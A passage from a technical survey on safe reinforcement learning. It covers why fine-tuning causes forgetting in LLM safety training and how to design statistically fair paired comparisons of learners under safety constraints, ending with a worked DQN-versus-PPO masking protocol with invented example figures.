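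*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that models that shifted more tended to forget more on one dataset, as expected, but less on another. Each correlation came from only six models, so this is weak evidence against the explanation. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides stronger support for the explanation because it changed the shift directly. It added a KL penalty to SFT, which almost eliminated forgetting but made the model somewhat worse at learning the new task.

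Theoretical papers offer other reasons for SFT to forget more. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that in a simplified model, SFT on new data alone eventually reduces the probability of old behavior to zero. If some of the training examples are old, the old behavior keeps a probability equal to their share of the data. Reinforcement learning retains the old behavior, but this analysis favors it by explicitly including that behavior in its target. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) attributes forgetting to the style of the examples, because learning to match it can disturb earlier predictions even when every example is correct. This is compatible with the KL explanation, since copying a style changes the model without improving its performance on the task.

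Unlike these experiments, safety training is meant to greatly change the model's responses to dangerous requests. Sun and colleagues measured the divergence for their own method, which builds on GRPO. It was high throughout responses to dangerous requests and low on general questions, and average capability stayed close to the original. A large shift therefore need not cause much forgetting if it is confined to the new task. However, they also trained the model on math, coding and other reasoning problems, which would have protected those skills anyway.

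Reinforcement learning can also make little progress at first if the model almost never behaves safely. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request once in 1,000 attempts. With eight responses per prompt, GRPO would sample a refusal for fewer than 1% of such prompts. If every harmful answer earns the same reward, every advantage for the remaining prompts is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A brief stage of SFT beforehand can supply examples of refusals, and Kim and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both start this way.

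In the three safety comparisons, SFT trained the model to imitate responses written by other models, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own responses. The comparisons therefore cannot show whether SFT on fresh, safe responses from the model itself would preserve as much capability as GRPO.

### Changing the direction of the safety update

Another way to test whether the update causes the loss is to keep GRPO and change only the direction in which it moves the model. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient for safety, g_s, and another for reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, they replace the safety gradient with

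g_s − (g_s · g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

which removes the part that opposes reasoning. For example, if g_s is (3, −2) and g_r is (0, 1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0). For very small steps, the safety update then cannot reduce the reasoning objective, but larger steps can still do so.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full method scored 93.1% on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, and solved 56 of the 166 coding problems in LiveCodeBench. Without the correction, the scores were 90.6% and 54 problems. Both differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The original model solved 66 of the coding problems, ten more than the model trained with the correction, although the authors write that their method effectively eliminates the loss of reasoning ability.

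## How to run a fair paired comparison

Chance could explain several of the differences in the experiments above, and unequal tuning or training could explain others. To test whether a constraint lowers one learner's performance more than another's, an experimenter needs four groups of training runs, called arms. The experimenter trains each of the two learners with and without the constraint.

### The quantity to estimate

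The interaction is the difference between the two measured costs:

I = (A free − A constrained) − (B free − B constrained)

Each term is the average return of one arm. If I is positive, the constraint costs A more than B.

Comparing only the constrained arms shows which learner scores higher under the constraint, which matters when choosing one, but it doesn't show which learner the constraint affects more. In the first worked example, learner A still scores 3 points more than learner B under the constraint, even though the measured costs are 7 for A and −5 for B.

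Testing each algorithm's performance cost separately doesn't show whether the costs differ. Suppose algorithms A and B are each run ten times with the constraint and ten times without it, the standard deviation in each condition is 10, and the costs are 12 for A and 7 for B. Each cost has a standard error of about 4.5, so A's cost is statistically significant and B's is not. This doesn't show that the constraint harms only A, because the costs differ by just 5, with a standard error of 6.3, and the data are therefore compatible with equal costs.

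The comparison can also depend on whether the loss is measured in points or percentages. If A falls from 100 to 80 and B from 50 to 40, A loses 10 more points, but both lose 20%. Percentages make sense only if a return of zero has a meaning, and in many tasks it doesn't, so points are the safer default. For example, Hamilton and colleagues added 5 to the reward for every pendulum step, which changed the highest possible return from 0 to 1,000 without changing the task.

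### How many seeds it takes

If all runs are independent and each arm has n runs with standard deviation σ, the variances of the four averages add up:

standard error of I = √(4σ²/n) = 2σ/√n

If the standard deviation is 10 points, ten seeds per arm give a standard error of 6.3 points and a 95% confidence interval of about ±13 points. With 50 seeds per arm, the standard error falls to 2.8 points and the interval narrows to about ±6 points.

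An experimenter can turn this around to plan the number of seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026) does so for a simple comparison of two arms. At the run-to-run variation in its experiments, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per arm, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes 99. Halving the effect quadruples the number of seeds. The variance of an interaction is twice that of a simple difference, so it needs twice as many seeds in each arm, and there are twice as many arms. For an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size Δ at the 5% level,

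n = 4 (1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/Δ² ≈ 31 σ²/Δ²

| Interaction to detect, σ = 10 | Seeds per arm | Runs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 8 | 32 |
| 10 points | 32 | 128 |
| 5 points | 126 | 504 |

Most safe-learning studies use far fewer seeds. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots with cost budgets, reports results for eight algorithms trained with 20 seeds on eight tasks, and calculates how precise those results would have been with fewer seeds. On average, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. If each of four arms has a similar mean and an interval of ±22%, the interval for the interaction is about ±44% of that mean. A typical five-seed study could therefore miss an interaction as large as a third of the mean score.

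Results from a few seeds can also look more precise than they are. On two of the tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

### What a shared seed can do

Pairing can reduce the number of runs. If a learner's free and constrained runs tend to do well or badly together, part of the noise cancels when one is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of ρ within each pair,

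standard error of I = 2σ √((1 − ρ)/n)

With ten pairs and a standard deviation of 10, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the standard error from 6.3 to 4.5. A correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 2.8, as much as 50 independent seeds would.

Giving both runs the same random seed seldom produces such a high correlation. The runs start with the same network and the same first state, but once the constraint changes one action, the next state differs, and each run then learns from different data. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that even identical seeds and settings can give different results, because some calculations on graphics processors are not exactly repeatable.

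Sharing one seeded random number generator across the whole program can undo the pairing before training starts. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two agents with networks of different sizes. Setting up the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two agents start from different positions. The paper recommends separate generators for the agent and the environment. A shield that picks replacement actions at random should also have its own generator, because it can cause the same problem.

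The experimenter can calculate the interaction separately for each seed and use the standard deviation of those values, which reflects whatever correlation exists, so there is no need to know the correlation in advance. If there is none, the 95% interval is only slightly wider; with ten seeds, it extends 2.26 standard errors either side instead of 2.03.

Testing all the trained agents on the same starting states and disturbances also helps, but it removes only the noise from testing. More test episodes cannot replace more training runs. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of power-grid tasks, compares methods with a sign-flip test. If two methods are equally good, each paired difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips the signs at random and checks how often the average is at least as large as the one observed. The benchmark pairs individual test episodes from five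 training seeds, but episodes from the same seed share a trained agent, so they are not independent evidence about the learning algorithm. With one difference per seed, there are only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even if all five differences favor the same method.

### Intervals and averages for uneven results

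The formulas above work best when results follow a bell curve, but results in reinforcement learning often do not. In one task studied by Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of DQN runs failed badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no failures (0.95¹⁰), in which case DQN looks better and more reliable than it is. They needed about 30 runs there to estimate the average accurately.

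One failed run can create a false interaction between algorithm and constraint. If an algorithm scores 90 in normal runs and 10 in failed ones, a single failure among ten constrained runs lowers their average to 82 and adds 8 points to the measured performance cost.

The experimenter can calculate a bootstrap interval for I without assuming a bell curve. The experimenter draws seeds at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. All four runs for each drawn seed go into the new set, which preserves the pairing. After calculating I for 10,000 such sets, the experimenter reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the values. This method cannot make up for too few runs, though. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per task, even when they pooled 26 Atari games.

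For comparisons across several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues recommend resampling the seeds within each task and reporting the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of scores so that a few extreme ones can't dominate the result. But if a mask prevents a rare collapse in training, its benefit lies in the lowest quarter, and the interquartile mean can hide it. Patterson and colleagues raise a similar objection to using the interquartile mean on a single task, so a safety study should also report the ordinary mean and the worst runs.

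Both papers recommend intervals over a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", because an interval also shows how large the effect might be. Testing many pairs of learners requires wider intervals. Five learners form ten pairs, so the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by ten.

### Unfair comparisons in published studies

More seeds make an unfair comparison more precise, not fairer. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate safe-learning studies from the original code, they found three practices that favored the safe method:

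- The safe agents started from an easier range of states than the ordinary agents.
- The ordinary agents had to keep going after accidents such as a crash, so they had to learn how to continue from situations that no real vehicle could recover from.
- The researchers tuned the settings of the safe method but left the ordinary one at its defaults.

After Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They report this in their introduction without naming the studies or giving figures, so we can't tell from their account how common the practices are. They add that many studies show results from only one seed, which lets researchers pick a favorable run.

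If one of these practices lowered both free arms by the same amount, it would cancel out of the interaction. But the amounts will probably differ, because learners respond differently to hard starting states and poor settings.

In one pendulum task, every agent started within 0.8 radians of upright, which left the override enough time to act, and the same termination rule applied to all agents. The time limit also has to be the same in all arms and long enough not to hide failures. Patterson and colleagues showed that cutting off episodes of a car-driving task after 200 steps instead of 10,000 made a learner look better and much more consistent. The training budget should usually be measured in steps rather than episodes, since a constraint that prevents crashes makes episodes longer.

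### Equal tuning for all four arms

Settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In Tomilin and colleagues' block-pushing task, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 25 with the benchmark's usual settings, while FOCOPS, another constrained algorithm, had 50. Lowering PPO-Lagrangian's clip limit, which restricts how far the policy can change in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised its return to 81 with almost the same safety cost. FOCOPS also improved with tuning, to 71 in a longer experiment. Each figure comes from only three seeds, but PPO-Lagrangian moved from well behind FOCOPS to ahead of it.

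Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, with learners that use only recorded data. In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, results varied more between settings than between seeds. Among the best quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. They suggest trying 25 to 50 settings as a practical compromise. In continuous control tasks, such a search found most of the possible improvement in scores, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A fair comparison may therefore need more tuning than finding one good agent does.

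Each of the four arms needs to be tuned separately, because adding the constraint may change the best settings. If the experimenter tunes only the unconstrained arms and reuses those settings, as Walter and colleagues did in their projection experiments, the measured performance loss includes the loss from outdated settings. That measurement makes sense if an engineer plans to add a shield to an existing program without retuning it, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

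Patterson and colleagues recommend trying the same number of settings for each algorithm, even if one has more parameters to adjust. For example, if an algorithm with one parameter is tested at six values, an algorithm with two parameters could be tested at every combination of three values of one and two values of the other.

The number of settings tried matters because the best result of a search is partly luck. Suppose 50 settings are all equally good, individual runs have a standard deviation of 10, and the experimenter scores each setting by its average over three runs. The highest average will typically be about 13 points too high. With ten settings, it would be about 9 points too high, so the arm with the larger search would gain about 4 points from luck alone. The remedy is to select a setting in one set of runs and measure its performance with new seeds. *The Formalism-Implementation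 Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) goes further and advises using different environments for tuning and for the final comparison.

### The same constraint, connected correctly

Both constrained arms must use the same safe action set in every state. All four arms should receive the same information, including anything the shield computes about the robot's position, so that the measured performance loss comes only from restricting the actions.

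When a mechanism overrides actions, the comparison can also depend on which action the learning tuple records. One version of the experiment should use the same tuple for both learners, and another should use the tuple that suits each one. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor results with random replacement, the interaction between discrete PPO and DQN was 0.31 when both recorded the executed action, but only 0.04 when both recorded the proposed one.

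Two more measurements help interpret the comparison. Running a random policy under the same constraint shows how much of the return the safety mechanism achieves by itself. In a simulator, where unsafe actions do no harm, every trained agent can also be tested with the mechanism on and off. This shows how much return the agent trained without the mechanism loses when it is added after training, and how much the agent trained with the mechanism depends on it.

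### Comparing returns at equal violation

A mask built on a verified safe set allows no violations, so both constrained arms are equally safe, but arms given the same cost budget may differ in safety. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian for the same number of steps with a cost budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian got higher returns on two of four tasks, but it used most of the budget on both, while SAC-Lagrangian's costs were 5.4 and 0.4. Some of the difference in return may be because SAC-Lagrangian used less of its budget.

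To remove this effect, an experimenter can train each learner with several budgets and compare returns at the same actual cost. Suppose that with a budget of 25, learner A gets a return of 80 at a cost of 24, while learner B gets 66 at a cost of 10. With a tighter budget, A gets 62 at a cost of 10. B's return is 4 points higher than A's at equal cost, although it was 14 points lower when both had a budget of 25.

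If no run of A has a cost of exactly 10, a straight line between its two nearest results gives a reasonable estimate. Choosing one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode can achieve any point on that line. The line shouldn't extend beyond the tested budgets. For PPO-Lagrangian, Tomilin and colleagues found that lowering the budget from 25 to 15 reduced returns by much more than raising it to 35 increased them.

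Violations during training need a separate comparison, since two learners can finish equally safe after very different numbers of violations. Tomilin and colleagues report how far each learner exceeded the budget, averaged over all of training and expressed as a fraction of the budget. P3O, a method that steadily increases its penalty for violations, learned the most efficiently of four methods but had the most violations by this measure on seven of eight tasks.

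### Different scales, floors and ceilings

Returns from different tasks need a common scale before an experimenter can average them. Omi and colleagues use

normalized score = (return − random policy's return) / (reference return − random policy's return)

where the reference is the average return in the recorded data. In an interaction, the random policy's return cancels from the numerators, so normalizing simply divides I by the distance between the two reference points. If the random policy earns 20 and the reference is 100, an interaction of 12 becomes 0.15. All four arms must use the same two reference points. Rescaling the constrained arms by the best constrained return would remove part of the cost that the experiment is supposed to measure.

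Once a learner's score reaches the bottom of the scale, its measured performance loss cannot get any larger. On the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, ordinary PPO earned 15.6, while PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and FOCOPS all earned 0.0. These equal losses don't show how the methods would compare on a task they could learn. The same problem arose when SAC failed to dock a spacecraft. When two learners both score close to the maximum, there is little room to measure a benefit.

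A constraint may also require no change in behavior. In a task where a humanoid has to stay below a low ceiling, ordinary PPO earned a reward of 5,230 with a safety cost of 20.2, already within the budget of 25. PPO-Lagrangian earned only 2,793, so its learner shortfall was at least 2,437 points. Such a task can reveal problems with a constrained learner, but not how it handles a real conflict between reward and safety.

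A short pilot can catch most of these problems. The unconstrained learners should score clearly above the random policy and below the maximum, and they should violate the constraint often enough for the constraint to matter.

### Calculating the constraint gap

In a small task with known transition probabilities, the experimenter can also calculate the best possible return exactly, which shows how much of each cost was unavoidable. For a mask, this means solving the task twice, once with all actions and once with only the allowed ones. The difference between the two optimal returns is the constraint gap, and each arm's shortfall is its optimal return minus the return it achieved.

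For a budget on average cost, the calculation is a linear program. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The program chooses these numbers to

maximize Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ d

where c is the cost of a step and d is the discounted budget. In addition, no x may be negative, and the visits to each state must match the arrivals there:

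Σₐ x(s, a) = P(start in s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′ that could lead to s. The best policy chooses each action a in state s with probability proportional to x(s, a), so the solution also shows where the policy needs to randomize.

The calculation must use the same score as the experiment. If the experiment reports undiscounted returns with a time limit, the solver must use undiscounted returns and the same limit, and include the number of remaining steps in the state. If the learner cannot observe the full state, the maximum for an agent that can is only an upper limit on the learner's score.

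### A protocol for DQN and PPO under one mask

For example, a robot might cross a grid to a charging point, earning 100 for arriving and losing 1 per step. The shortest route takes ten steps, and the fifth crosses thin ice, which breaks 2% of the time and ends the episode. A route around the ice takes 16 steps. The mask blocks every move onto the ice. The best free policy earns 0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × (−5) = 88.1 on average, and the best masked policy earns 84, so the constraint gap is 4.1.

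1. **Fix the question.** The interaction is PPO's measured cost minus DQN's, and the smallest difference of interest is 8 points. If a pilot gives a standard deviation of 10, the formula requires 50 seeds per arm. Every run lasts 200,000 steps, and the program also records the number of episodes.
2. **Match the conditions.** All four arms have the same starting state, the same 100-step time limit and the same rule for broken ice. All receive the list of ice-free moves as an input, but only the masked arms have to obey it.
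3. **Check the masks.** Both learners must apply the mask in their updates as well as when choosing actions, and both record the action they chose. As a test, DQN's values on a tiny map should match the exact solution.
4. **Run the baselines.** A random policy, with and without the mask, shows whether the learners are stuck near the floor.
5. **Tune.** Each arm tries 40 settings, with one run on each of three maps that the final comparison does not use. This takes 480 runs. If the best setting lies at the edge of its range, the experimenter widens the range and gives every arm the same number of extra trials.
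6. **Train.** The chosen settings run with 50 new seeds per arm, 200 runs in all, with separate random number generators for the networks, exploration and the ice.
7. **Test.** Each agent completes 100 episodes with the mask on and 100 with it off, and all agents face the same random numbers for the ice. DQN stops exploring at random. PPO's main score comes from sampling its policy, with the score for always taking its most probable action reported alongside.
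8. **Analyze.** The experimenter calculates the interaction for each seed and a bootstrap interval for the average, and publishes the results of every run.

The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Arm | Average return | Best possible | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, free | 85 | 88.1 | 3.1 |
| DQN, masked | 82 | 84 | 2.0 |
| PPO, free | 84 | 88.1 | 4.1 |
| PPO, masked | 72 | 84 | 12.0 |

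The mask lowered DQN's performance by 3 points and PPO's by 12, so the interaction is 9 points. If the runs are uncorrelated, its 95% interval is about 3 to 15, which excludes zero but leaves the size uncertain. The constraint gap accounts for 4.1 points of each drop. The mask also increased PPO's shortfall by 7.9 points and reduced DQN's by 1.1, and the difference between these two changes is the 9-point interaction.

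Longer training would show whether masked PPO only learns more slowly. If it catches up after a million steps, the interaction concerns learning speed, not the final policy. Even if it doesn't, the result applies only to these versions of DQN and PPO on this map. Finding the property responsible would require comparing further pairs of algorithms that are more alike, such as Sarsa and Q-learning. The comparison also needs more maps and tasks. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 10 to 15 from their 57 continuous-control tasks, 20% to 25% of the sets had a different winner from the full collection.
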